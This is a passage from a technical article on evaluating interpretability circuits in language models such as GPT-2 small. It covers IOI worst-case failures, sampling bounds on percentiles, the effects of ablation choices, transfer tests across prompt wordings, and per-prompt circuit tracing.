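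The worst IOI pair combined "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with a corrupted sentence in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink. The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". That answer probably came from the corrupted sentence, where "them" fits naturally because Daniel could be giving the drink to both Samuel and Adam. "Them" was the circuit's top answer in eight of the ten worst pairs. In the other two, the circuit still ranked the right name first, despite a divergence above 13.

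Six of these ten pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic. These ten pairs alone are weak evidence, because four of them use the same sentence about Erica, Justin and a kiss, and the four without a kiss or necklace are about basketballs. But when they grouped the million pairs by object, the circuit again did especially badly on kisses and necklaces among the highest scores. It also did badly on some other objects and some combinations of object and place.

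The docstring failures had a more obvious source. Seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, a function whose parameters included "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", which wasn't in the clean prompt. In one case the next parameter was "old", which the model ranked first. Components outside the circuit evidently influence the answer strongly, at least when their input contains three versions of the same word.

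The greater-than circuit kept the model's top answer in all ten of its worst cases, though these came from only two clean sentences. The number of valid year endings helps explain its high divergence scores. After 1694, only the five endings from 95 to 99 are valid, while the corrupted prompts all have years ending in 01, which allow 98 endings. If the model spread its probability evenly over the valid endings in each case, the divergence between the two outputs would be log(98/5), or about 3. The actual maximum was 5.31, so the number of valid endings is a better explanation of which prompts scored worst than of how high their scores were.

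### Whether the pairing was unfair

The original work on these circuits did not test them on such mixtures. In the original IOI data, a corrupted prompt has the same place and object as the clean prompt it is paired with, and only the names differ. With mixed pairs, the circuit receives activations from a prompt about a house and a basketball, while the rest of the network supplies activations from a prompt about a garden and a drink. One could reasonably object that this tests a claim nobody had made.

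Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso answer that Wang and colleagues' explanation of IOI does not depend on the place or the object, so if the explanation is right, changing either one outside the circuit should make no difference. This is a good answer when measuring the choice between the two names, but a weaker one for KL divergence, which takes in every word in the vocabulary. The object may well affect how likely words such as "her" or "them" are after "gave a kiss to".

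With the original pairing, the averages support the objection. The mean divergence for IOI falls from 5.15 to 0.59, so most of it came from the mixing. For greater-than, hardly any divergence remains. The circuit's top answer on this task sometimes differed from the model's, but it was always a valid year. After 1520, for example, the model's top choices were the round numbers 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22.

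The worst cases for the other two circuits improved much less. The IOI maximum of 8.83 is 15 times the new mean and more than 15 standard deviations above it, and the docstring maximum is about nine standard deviations above its mean. The failures also became more damaging to the explanation. In all ten of the bad IOI cases in the paper's appendix, the circuit's top prediction was the repeated name, a mistake the S-inhibition heads are supposed to prevent. In one prompt, Jacob gave a necklace to somebody at a house he had visited with Stephen, and the circuit predicted "Jacob" with a logit more than six points above its next choice.

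Eight of these ten sentences were about a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these are only three of the dataset's eight objects. A mismatch between objects can't be the cause, because the clean and corrupted prompts had the same object. The romantic pattern therefore still appears in the fairer test, but nobody has yet traced it to particular heads.

### How many prompts a worst-case claim needs

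The worst score in a sample depends on how many prompts the researcher tried. A high percentile is easier to estimate, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive how many samples the estimate needs. Let $x_p$ be the true $p$-th percentile of the divergence, meaning that a fraction $p$ of all pairs score below it. The researcher draws $n$ independent pairs, sorts their scores in ascending order, and takes the score at position $\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil$ as an upper bound $\hat{x}_p$. The margin $\varepsilon$ selects a slightly higher score, so the bound is less likely to fall below $x_p$.

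The bound is too low only if at least $\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil$ of the scores fall below $x_p$. Each score does so with probability $p$, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}(\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\; p)$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}(k; n, p)$ is the probability of at most $k$ successes in $n$ trials. To bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01, a researcher needs 1,282 samples. The bound is then the 1,231st score from the bottom, or the 52nd from the top. If that score is 8, the researcher can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all pairs score no higher than 8.

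Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula that needs no binomial table:

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) \ge 1 - e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.95 gives $n = \ln 20 / (2 \times 0.01^2)$, or 14,979, almost twelve times as many as necessary. The formula overestimates $n$ because it ignores $p$, so it must hold for the median as well as for the tail, where the binomial count varies much less.

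A wider margin reduces the number of samples needed. With a margin of 0.04, 59 samples are enough for the 95th percentile, but the bound is then the highest score in the sample and may be far above the true percentile. Rarer failures require more samples. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236. No number of samples can bound the maximum this way, so 14.64 is only the score of the worst pair sampled.

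The formula requires independent samples, and the million crossed pairs are not independent. Each clean prompt appears in 1,000 pairs, so one awkward prompt can produce 1,000 high scores. Any kind of prompt missing from the first 1,000 draws is also missing from all the pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore cautiously count the million pairs as 1,000 samples, which gives their bound on the 95th percentile a confidence of 92% with a margin of 0.01. For the run with the original pairing, they drew a million separate pairs, and the confidence is 99% even with a margin of 0.0005.

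Such a bound also applies only to the distribution that the samples came from. The IOI generator chooses among eight objects with equal probability, so the percentiles describe only sentences about those eight, and the researchers ask what would happen if Mary planned to give an atomic bomb instead. The percentiles also depend on how often each object appears. If kisses and necklaces made up 1% of the prompts instead of a quarter, the circuit could fail on all of them without changing the 95th percentile much.

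*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces sampling with proof. Its method certifies that the logit difference stays within a set tolerance for every input in a continuous region around a known one. Circuits found this way held throughout their regions, while circuits of similar size that had passed a sampled check held over substantially less. The proofs take longer to compute, and the guarantee covers only that region, which would not normally include a sentence with a different object.

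### The model's own mistakes

GPT-2 small occasionally prefers the wrong name, and a circuit that explains how the model chooses should make the same errors on the same prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits agreed with the model, separating the prompts it got right from those it got wrong. With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of its correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. Three circuits found by automated methods agreed with the model on at most 41.7% of its errors.

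Low agreement on the model's errors would barely lower an overall score. In one of the study's test sets, the model made 225 errors in 26,000 prompts. At that rate, a circuit that matches the model on 99.5% of its correct answers and 15.2% of its errors would match it on 98.8% of all prompts.

When the model makes an error, it might prefer the wrong name by only a tiny margin. Almost any disturbance would then flip its answer, and ablation is a large one. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by equally small margins. On multiple-choice science questions, the small margins explained much of the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors, and sometimes all of it. For Llama-3.1 8B on one set of questions, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below the 54.9% for errors. On IOI, a gap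 remained for every circuit and ablation they tested.

When one automated search gave errors half of the total weight, the circuit's agreement with the model on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but its agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Adding heads to Wang and colleagues' circuit worked better. With 63 additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors on new prompts, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The same number of random additions helped less, as did a constant push towards the repeated name. So at least some of the model's errors come from heads that the circuit leaves out, though 63 additions greatly enlarge a circuit of 26 heads.

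### How much of the score comes from the ablation

The often-quoted 87% for IOI depends on testing details that have little to do with the circuit. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as heads with particular connections but tested it by ablating heads, which leaves every connection among the remaining heads in place, including those outside the circuit. In a summary of their work, Miller and colleagues report that cutting these extra connections raised the average score to close to 150%. This is further from a perfect match of 100% than 87% is, so the circuit as described was less faithful than the circuit as tested.

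Smaller choices also shifted the result. The score fell when Miller and colleagues ablated at every token position instead of only at those the circuit specifies. It rose when they averaged the replacement values over more three-name sentences. They could match the original 87% only with a handful of sentences per template, and they suspect that an average over so few is still biased towards particular wrong names. Prompts with the repeated name first scored consistently higher than prompts with it second.

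The sports circuit shows the largest swing. It comes from work on how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, and the original test used mean ablation. With resample ablation, its accuracy fell to zero. Each corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport, so the replaced values actively promoted a wrong answer, while mean ablation only removed information. (The original researchers were looking for where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have the full circuit, so this doesn't refute them.)

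The right ablation depends on the research question. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name rather than another kind of word, because mean ablation leaves that effect in place.

Even within a single method, the IOI circuit recovered over 10,000% of the logit difference on some prompts. Scores this high probably reflect the formula, which divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's, more than they reflect the circuit. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.02 and the circuit's is 3, the score is 15,000%, even though the circuit's output may be ordinary. But a few extreme ratios can't explain why scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues want researchers to report the worst case and to treat low variance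 between prompts as a mark of a good circuit.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives a reason not to judge a circuit by a single prompt. Two very different functions can agree at one point, so a match on one prompt is weak evidence that a circuit works as the model does. A mismatch can also mislead, because adding edges that belong in the circuit may move its output on that prompt away from the model's, even as the circuit gets closer to the model over the whole task. This is a good argument against redesigning a circuit because it fails on one sentence. The argument is weaker when several failures share a feature, as the sentences about kisses and necklaces do.

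### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits, and automated methods use it to guide their search. In that role the score only has to put the candidates in the right order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it does, by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. For each circuit $S$ they computed a faithfulness score on 100 validation prompts,

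$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_S) \right]$$

where $p_M$ and $p_S$ are the output distributions of the model and the ablated circuit. The minus sign makes higher scores better. On 100 other prompts they measured held-out behaviour, $Q(S)$, which is the share of cases where the circuit gives the same answer as the model, mistakes included. (For greater-than, any valid year counted.) They always measured $Q$ with resample ablation and varied the ablation for $F$. Faithfulness misranks a pair if the circuit with the higher $F$ has the lower $Q$.

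They ran four automated methods on four tasks in pretrained models, including IOI, greater-than and docstring. Even with resample ablation for both measures, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Rates were similar for scores based on the logit difference or on probabilities. The problem also appeared when the researchers made candidate circuits by randomly swapping components in and out of published ones, so the search methods were not its only source.

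Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss in $Q$ of between 0.87 and 1.96 percentage points. Each $Q$ is based on 100 prompts with three corrupted prompts apiece, so a loss of that size is three to six answers out of 300, and another set of prompts could easily reverse some of the pairs. The 13.2% to 24.4% therefore reflects how often the order is unreliable more than how often a researcher would pick a much worse circuit. But among the circuits made by random swaps, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs under resample ablation differed by at least five points.

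Zero ablation was far worse. On greater-than, it misranked 53.4% of the randomly edited pairs, about as many as random choice would, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher gave valid answers 25.5 points less often on average. Some of this disagreement comes from comparing two ablations, since $Q$ still used resampling, and Miller and colleagues' results give good reason to expect different ablations to rank circuits differently.

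Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablation leaves the circuit's components intact but changes the signals they receive, so a circuit can score well because it still works with the replacement values. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's normal signals outside both circuits, trying up to 50 selections of signals per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score on both the validation and held-out prompts.

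That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of 50 attempts are likely to succeed by luck, and the largest selections restored 80% of the eligible groups of connections, which undoes most of the ablation. The smallest selections, which restored about 5% of the groups, are better evidence. They corrected the ranking on the validation prompts in 72 cases, and in 60 of those the same selection also corrected it on the held-out prompts. A few signals from outside a circuit can therefore change which circuit looks more faithful. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new score, because the restored signals may give the circuit information it could not have computed.

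Held-out behaviour is a better target than faithfulness for someone who cares about the model's answers, but a circuit can match every answer without using the model's mechanism. $Q$ is also an average, so the circuit with the best $Q$ may still fail whenever the gift is a necklace. The IOI prompts in this comparison all put the two names in the same order, so the ranking could change with different wording.

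## Does a circuit found on one wording work on another?

To find out, researchers look for one circuit on each of two wordings, run both on the same test prompts, and see how much worse the borrowed circuit does. This is a transfer test. Rai and colleagues, who ran such tests on four tasks, measure the shortfall as

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Here $D_j$ is the test set for wording $j$, $C_j$ is the circuit found on that wording, and $C_i$ is the circuit found on another. Faithfulness, $f$, is scaled so that an empty circuit scores 0 and a circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Both circuits are scored on the same prompts because some wordings produce low scores for every circuit. A drop from 0.9 on one wording to 0.7 on another would be little evidence of poor transfer if the second wording's own circuit also scored 0.7.

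A small shortfall can still be due to chance, because each test set has 200 prompts and another 200 would give slightly different scores. To measure this variation, Rai and colleagues resampled each test set twice at random, with replacement, and scored the wording's own circuit on both samples. They did this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores as that wording's noise floor. They count a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two wordings' noise floors.

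The median floor was 0.056, but floors were as low as 0.013 for some addition prompts and as high as 0.219 on another task, so a shortfall of 0.1 can be a clear failure on some prompts and within the floor on others. One wording had a floor of about 1.22 because an empty circuit did almost as well on it as the full model, and the formula divides by the difference between the two. The researchers dropped the only comparison that used this wording.

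This noise floor accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts for a single wording in half and found a circuit on each half, the two circuits had an edge overlap of only 0.58.

### Prompts that repeat both names

The three-step IOI algorithm gives no answer when both names occur twice, so such prompts are a good test of the circuit. Nainani and colleagues made one kind by adding "Mary was happy" before the sentence about John's gift, and a second kind by also adding "Mary sat on a bench". They ran GPT-2 small and the original IOI circuit on 200 prompts of each kind and divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's.

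| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's preference for "Mary" shrinks by almost two thirds, while the circuit's stays near 3. The circuit should have failed on the new prompts if it carried out the three-step algorithm, and it should have got worse as the model did if it explained the model. The ratio of the circuit's preference to the model's rises partly because the model's falls, but the difference between them in logits also grows, from 0.37 to 0.60 to 1.95.

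### How the ablation gives away the answer

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's high scores to the way researchers test it. They call the effect S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject, "John". On a prompt with two mentions of each name, it works as follows:

1. The original search used prompts in which only "John" repeats. The circuit therefore has a path for information about repeats that starts at the second "John", and no such path from any other word.
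2. To test the circuit, the researchers mean-ablate every path outside it. On the new prompts, this removes the path from the second "Mary".
3. The duplicate token and induction heads now pass on the information that "John" is a repeat, but not that "Mary" is one too.
4. The S-inhibition heads depend on this information, so they steer the name movers away from "John".
5. The name movers copy "Mary", which is the right answer.

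In the full model, both repeats produce a signal, and the two signals compete. The attention weights are consistent with this. One S-inhibition head, 8.6, attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. One duplicate token head and two induction heads also attended about equally to the two names in the model and more to "John" in the circuit. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attended much more to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still ranks the right name higher on about 89% of these prompts.

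So the circuit does well because the researchers decided which name to discard when they chose which paths to keep. If they had kept the path from the second "Mary" and ablated the one from the second "John", the same heads would presumably have picked "John". This problem could not show up in the original prompts, where only "John" repeats.

### Reusing the heads

Nainani and colleagues then restored some of the ablated paths in the original circuit, looking for circuits that match the model on the new prompts. With "Mary" twice, the best match came from adding ten edges that carry information from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads. This lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621, for a faithfulness of 0.77. With "Mary" three times, they added ten more edges for the third "Mary" and reached a faithfulness of 0.79. Both circuits are better explanations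 of the model than the original circuit, although they do worse at the task.

They also repeated the path patching from the original IOI work on the new prompts. The same heads had the largest effects, and no new head had an effect large enough to be added, so the new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original. The original circuit has 110 edges and the new ones have 120 and 130, which gives edge overlaps of 92% and 85% with the original.

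The paper concludes that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well". This is fair for the heads, because the path patching considered every head in the model and could have found different ones. The edge overlaps are weaker evidence, because the researchers kept all 110 original edges and added to them. With ten additions, the overlap could not have been below 110/120, or 92%. A search from scratch might have dropped some of the 110. The new circuits also miss more than a fifth of the model's logit difference, and some of that could come from heads that neither circuit includes.

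The original circuit does not explain what GPT-2 small does with the new prompts. It predicts a strong preference for "Mary" however often her name appears, but the model's actual preference is weak and falls with each mention. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is not faithful on these prompts, so the objection is to the word "generalizes", which covers both the reuse of the circuit's parts and the accuracy of the explanation.

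The three-step algorithm also needs revising, because the model has to choose between two repeated names. Both the model and the new circuit for prompts with "Mary" twice did better when "Mary" came before "John" at the start of the prompt. Nainani and colleagues found that head 2.2, a previous token head, attends mostly to whichever name came first, which may be part of how the model chooses. They left the rest of the explanation for later work.

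### 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues tested transfer much more widely, on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their four tasks were IOI, addition, continuing a repeated list of names, and entity binding, where a prompt lists the object in each of several boxes and asks what one box contains. They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, found a circuit for each on 600 prompts, and kept the top 5% of edges. They compared only variants that differed along one dimension, such as the number of people or whether the prompt used names or letters. Only Llama could do the addition tests, and GPT-2 small was also too inaccurate for entity binding.

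| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The two circuits each worked on the other's prompts in fewer than a third of the pairs. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The pairs also aren't independent, because each circuit appears in several of them.

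Some of the entity binding variants listed eight boxes and differed only in which box the question was about, so a person would hardly regard them as different tasks. On Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the eighth box scored 0.93 on those questions, while the first-box circuit scored 0.27 on them. (Rai and colleagues say the first-box circuit fell from 0.93 to 0.27, but in their full results it scored 0.80 on its own questions.) Circuits for neighbouring positions shared more edges, with overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, than those for the first and eighth, with 0.41. Transfer also got weaker with distance.

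In the other direction, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, well above the 0.80 scored by the circuit found on those questions. This counts as a successful transfer because, under the rule, only low scores count against a circuit. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight boxes also passes on lists of two, with a score of 1.98. S2 hacking is a reason to be suspicious of such high scores. By the same rule, the original IOI circuit would transfer to prompts with three mentions of "Mary", since it scored 2.586 and the new circuit scored only 0.79.

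The rule can also count a good circuit as a failure. On questions asking Qwen about the third box, the eighth-box circuit scored 0.96 and the third-box circuit scored 1.08. The eighth-box circuit is closer to the ideal value of 1, but the rule counts this as a failed transfer, which puts the pair among the seven that fail in both directions. Measuring each circuit's distance from 1 would reclassify that pair, and probably many others.

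Rai and colleagues suggest that a circuit may transfer in only one direction because one mechanism includes the other, or because the two partly overlap. The search may also have found a poor circuit for one of the variants. For example, Qwen's circuit for lists of three boxes scored only 0.41 on its own prompts, and the circuits for all six other list lengths scored higher on them. The three-box circuit also fell well short on every other length. It accounts for six of the 86 one-way pairs.

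The seven pairs that fail both ways are stronger evidence of different mechanisms, though some of the margins are small. Three of the seven involve questions about the eighth box. A fourth, on Llama, compares IOI prompts with three people to prompts that repeat the second name. The other three, one per model, compare prompts that use names to prompts that use labels such as "Person X". On GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on the label prompts, while the circuit found on labels scored 0.83. The label prompts end with the word "Person", so the model could attend to what followed "Person" earlier, as induction heads do. That would be a different mechanism, but Rai and colleagues did not test for it.

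Their prompts that repeat the second name closely resemble those of Nainani and colleagues, but on GPT-2 small the ordinary IOI circuit scored 0.61 on them rather than far above 1. This is probably because these circuits specify which heads connect but not at which words. A path that stays open for the second "John" then also stays open for the second "Mary", so the ablation doesn't reveal the answer.

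No pair failed in both directions for addition or repeated lists. Llama's circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an edge overlap of only 0.36, but both circuits scored 0.93 on two-number prompts and 0.90 on three-number prompts. Pairs that failed in both directions had a higher median overlap, 0.45. The median was 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both, close to the 0.58 for two halves of a single variant. Low overlap is therefore a poor predictor of whether a circuit will transfer.

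### One circuit for two tasks

Finding a single circuit for a dataset that pools all the wordings is risky, because the circuit can score well while combining two mechanisms, as happened with the mixture of addition and entity binding on Llama. Rai and colleagues ran the same experiment on other tasks and models.

In all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with the main search method, the circuit found on a mix of prompts from both tasks scored at least 0.46 on each task. Circuits found on one task and tested on the other scored below 0.30 in 13 of 20 cases. On GPT-2 small, the circuit for repeated lists scored −0.47 on indirect object identification (IOI), worse than an empty circuit, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. With only 30% IOI prompts in the mix, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the score of a circuit found on IOI alone.

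Judging by its edges, the mixed circuit seems to combine two mechanisms instead of capturing one that the tasks share. In the mixture of addition and entity binding, 28% of the mixed circuit's edges were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. Since the mixed circuit was no larger than the others, the single-task circuits must contain many edges that their tasks don't need. A circuit with 5% of the model's edges, or about 1,600 in GPT-2 small, is apparently large enough for two mechanisms.

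Rai and colleagues claim only that a search can merge mechanisms, because the effect does not always appear. A cruder search method reproduced it in seven of nine cases. One exception was the main example, addition and entity binding on Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Even so, a high score on a varied dataset is not evidence that the model handles all of it in the same way.

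### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups first, then finding a circuit for each group. Their method scores every edge on every prompt, as the usual search does, but does not average the scores straight away. For each prompt, it keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. It then compresses each set to 20 numbers and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts. Other researchers have clustered IOI prompts in a related way, using a separate circuit for each prompt.

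On mixtures of different tasks, the method produced groups that each contained prompts from only one task, on all three models. It received no labels and chose the number of groups itself. On GPT-2 small, each group's circuit scored well on its own task and near zero on almost all prompts from the other. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked about equally well on both tasks.

Within a single task, the results were mixed. In the seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, 87% to 100% of the prompts fell into a group dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. In four of the seven, the groups' circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random splits produced a boundary between variants in two of the seven. In the other 129 pairs, grouping did not consistently beat random splits.

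For these within-task results, the researchers also set the number of groups to match the number of variants they had written, because the method typically divided two or three variants into ten groups when it chose the number itself. A user with an unlabelled dataset would not know how many variants it contained.

Separate groups don't always mean separate mechanisms, either. On Llama, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, even though the circuit for each works equally well on the other's prompts. It evidently picked up some difference in processing that doesn't affect transfer. But it doesn't respond to every change in wording. It failed to separate entity binding prompts with commas from those with full stops. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test, and leave open how to identify what the prompts in a group have in common and how to assign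 new prompts to a group.

### Whether shared circuits predict the model's own success

A transfer test checks whether an explanation also holds on new prompts where the model still succeeds. Two other studies test the model itself, to see whether using a similar circuit for two versions of a task means it will be good at both.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* divides a task into subtasks and estimates how much ablating each edge would change the model's output on each one. This gives a list of edge scores for every subtask, with no cutoff between edges inside and outside the circuit. The model counts as stable if

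$$\inf_{S} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\left[K(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

Here $c_s$ is the list of edge scores for subtask $s$, and $K$ is the rank correlation between two lists, which is 1 if they put the edges in the same order. $S$ is one way of dividing the task into subtasks. The formula averages the correlation between subtasks for each division, and the lowest average must exceed a threshold $\varepsilon$.

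The main example is addition in Gemma-2-2B with numbers of one to eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks, one for each combination of lengths. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families. Sums with a longer first number were in different families from sums with a longer second number. Swapping the numbers does not change the answer, so properly learned addition would not require treating the two cases differently. Gemma's accuracy also differed between such pairs, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. However, the number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one, and most of the families appeared at thresholds between 0.58 and 0.79.

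A model should sometimes use different circuits for two forms of a task. The paper also reports tests of phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions. In expressions that use only "not", adding brackets never changes the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits for the two forms, and its accuracy fell by 40% when brackets were added. In expressions that use both "and" and "not", brackets can change the answer, so the circuits should differ. They did, and accuracy held steady. A researcher therefore has to know beforehand whether two subtasks require the same procedure, which limits the measure's use for predicting failures on unfamiliar tasks.

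de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested the prediction on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

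Their circuits consist of MLP neurons at the last word of the prompt. To score a neuron, they compared each problem $x$, such as 44 + 22, with a version $x'$ that has the opposite sign, 44 − 22:

$$\text{score}_i = \left(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\right) \nabla_i M$$

The first factor is the change in the neuron's activation between the two versions. The second is the gradient, with respect to that activation, of $M$, the model's preference for its answer to $x$ over its answer to $x'$. A neuron scores highly if the change in its activation pushes the model towards the answer it gives to $x$. The method uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it needs no answer key. The numeric circuit is the top 1% of neurons by this score on problems written in digits.

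The numeric circuit had an average overlap of 0.145 with the English circuit, 0.078 with the Spanish and 0.069 with the Italian. These overlaps are small, but two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 0.005. Accuracy was also highest for English, then Spanish, then Italian. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian correlation was not statistically significant. These correlations are uncertain because there were only 13 models, several from the same families, and better models might simply have both more overlap and higher accuracy.

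The results for individual problems avoid that difficulty, because they compare problems within one model. De Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the numeric circuit's neurons on each problem written in words. Models more often answered correctly when the total was higher. The median correlation between the total and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. Because the scores are approximations, the researchers also replaced the neurons' activations directly. The relationship was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and much weaker for random neurons.

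On Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit total did at least as well as two classifiers trained to predict correctness from the model's activations. But the model's uncertainty about its next token, a simpler measure, did better. In Spanish, uncertainty accounted for 20.4% of the variation in correctness, compared with 5.3% for the circuit total. The total still added some information in all three languages. None of these comparisons controlled for the difficulty of the sums, and the model might both engage the circuit more and answer correctly more often when the sums are easy.

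When a problem written in words barely engaged the numeric circuit, the model almost always got it wrong, but when it engaged the circuit strongly, the answer could still be right or wrong. GPT-2 small similarly did worse on the prompts that repeat Mary's name, where it used the same heads but had a weaker preference for "Mary".

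## When two inputs give different circuits, is the computation different?

Llama's circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had low edge overlap, yet each circuit worked on the other task's prompts. A researcher who saw only the low overlap would probably have inferred from the different circuits that the model adds two numbers in one way and three in another.

Two inputs can give different circuits even when the computation is the same, because a model often has more than one route for the same information. If a search keeps one route for some prompts and another for the rest, the circuits will differ even though the model processes all the prompts the same way. It can also be a mistake to infer the same computation from a head that appears in two circuits, since the head can respond to different information in each.

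Two papers from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions. One traces a separate circuit for every IOI prompt and finds that different kinds of prompt use different mechanisms. The other extracts 75 circuits for a copying task and finds no reliable evidence that the differences between them matter.

### Tracing a circuit for a single prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging over prompts by tracing each prompt's circuit from a single run of the model. Their method, ACC++, needs no corrupted prompts because it asks why each head attends where it does. A head's attention from one token to an earlier one depends on the score

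$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ is the residual stream at the attending token, $x_s$ is the stream at the attended token, and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights. The sum splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions using singular value decomposition. In each pair, $u_k$ is a direction at the attending token, $v_k$ is the matching direction at the attended token, and $\sigma_k$ is how strongly the head responds when both are present.

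The tracing then works backwards:

1. Start with the heads that directly affect the right answer's logit, and note which tokens they attend to.
2. Split the residual stream at those tokens into what each earlier component wrote, and split each of those outputs along the head's directions. One component writing in one direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, and remove signals from the largest down until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit.
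4. Do the same for the heads that wrote those signals.

The threshold for IOI is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head attended to all tokens equally. At the final "to" in the sentence about John and Mary, the 14th token, the threshold is 2.5/14, or about 0.18. The average IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 85 nodes and 154 edges. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so every circuit leaves out part of the computation.

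### One head, two kinds of signal

Franco and colleagues traced circuits on IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders, keeping only prompts the model answered correctly. They described each circuit by its edges and the direction each edge uses, measured the overlap between every pair of circuits, and grouped similar ones. The circuits in GPT-2 small split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. The circuits in Pythia-160M formed many smaller groups that matched differences in wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then".

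To see how the two groups in GPT-2 small differed, the researchers picked a typical circuit from each and compared the signals that reached each head. Many were similar, but the signals reaching head 9.9, a name mover, pointed in partly opposite directions (their similarity was negative).

In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes the same signal at "to". Head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the correct name comes first, this signal doesn't apply to it, and head 9.9 relies on vaguer ones, such as a signal for words in parallel structures that mirror an earlier element.

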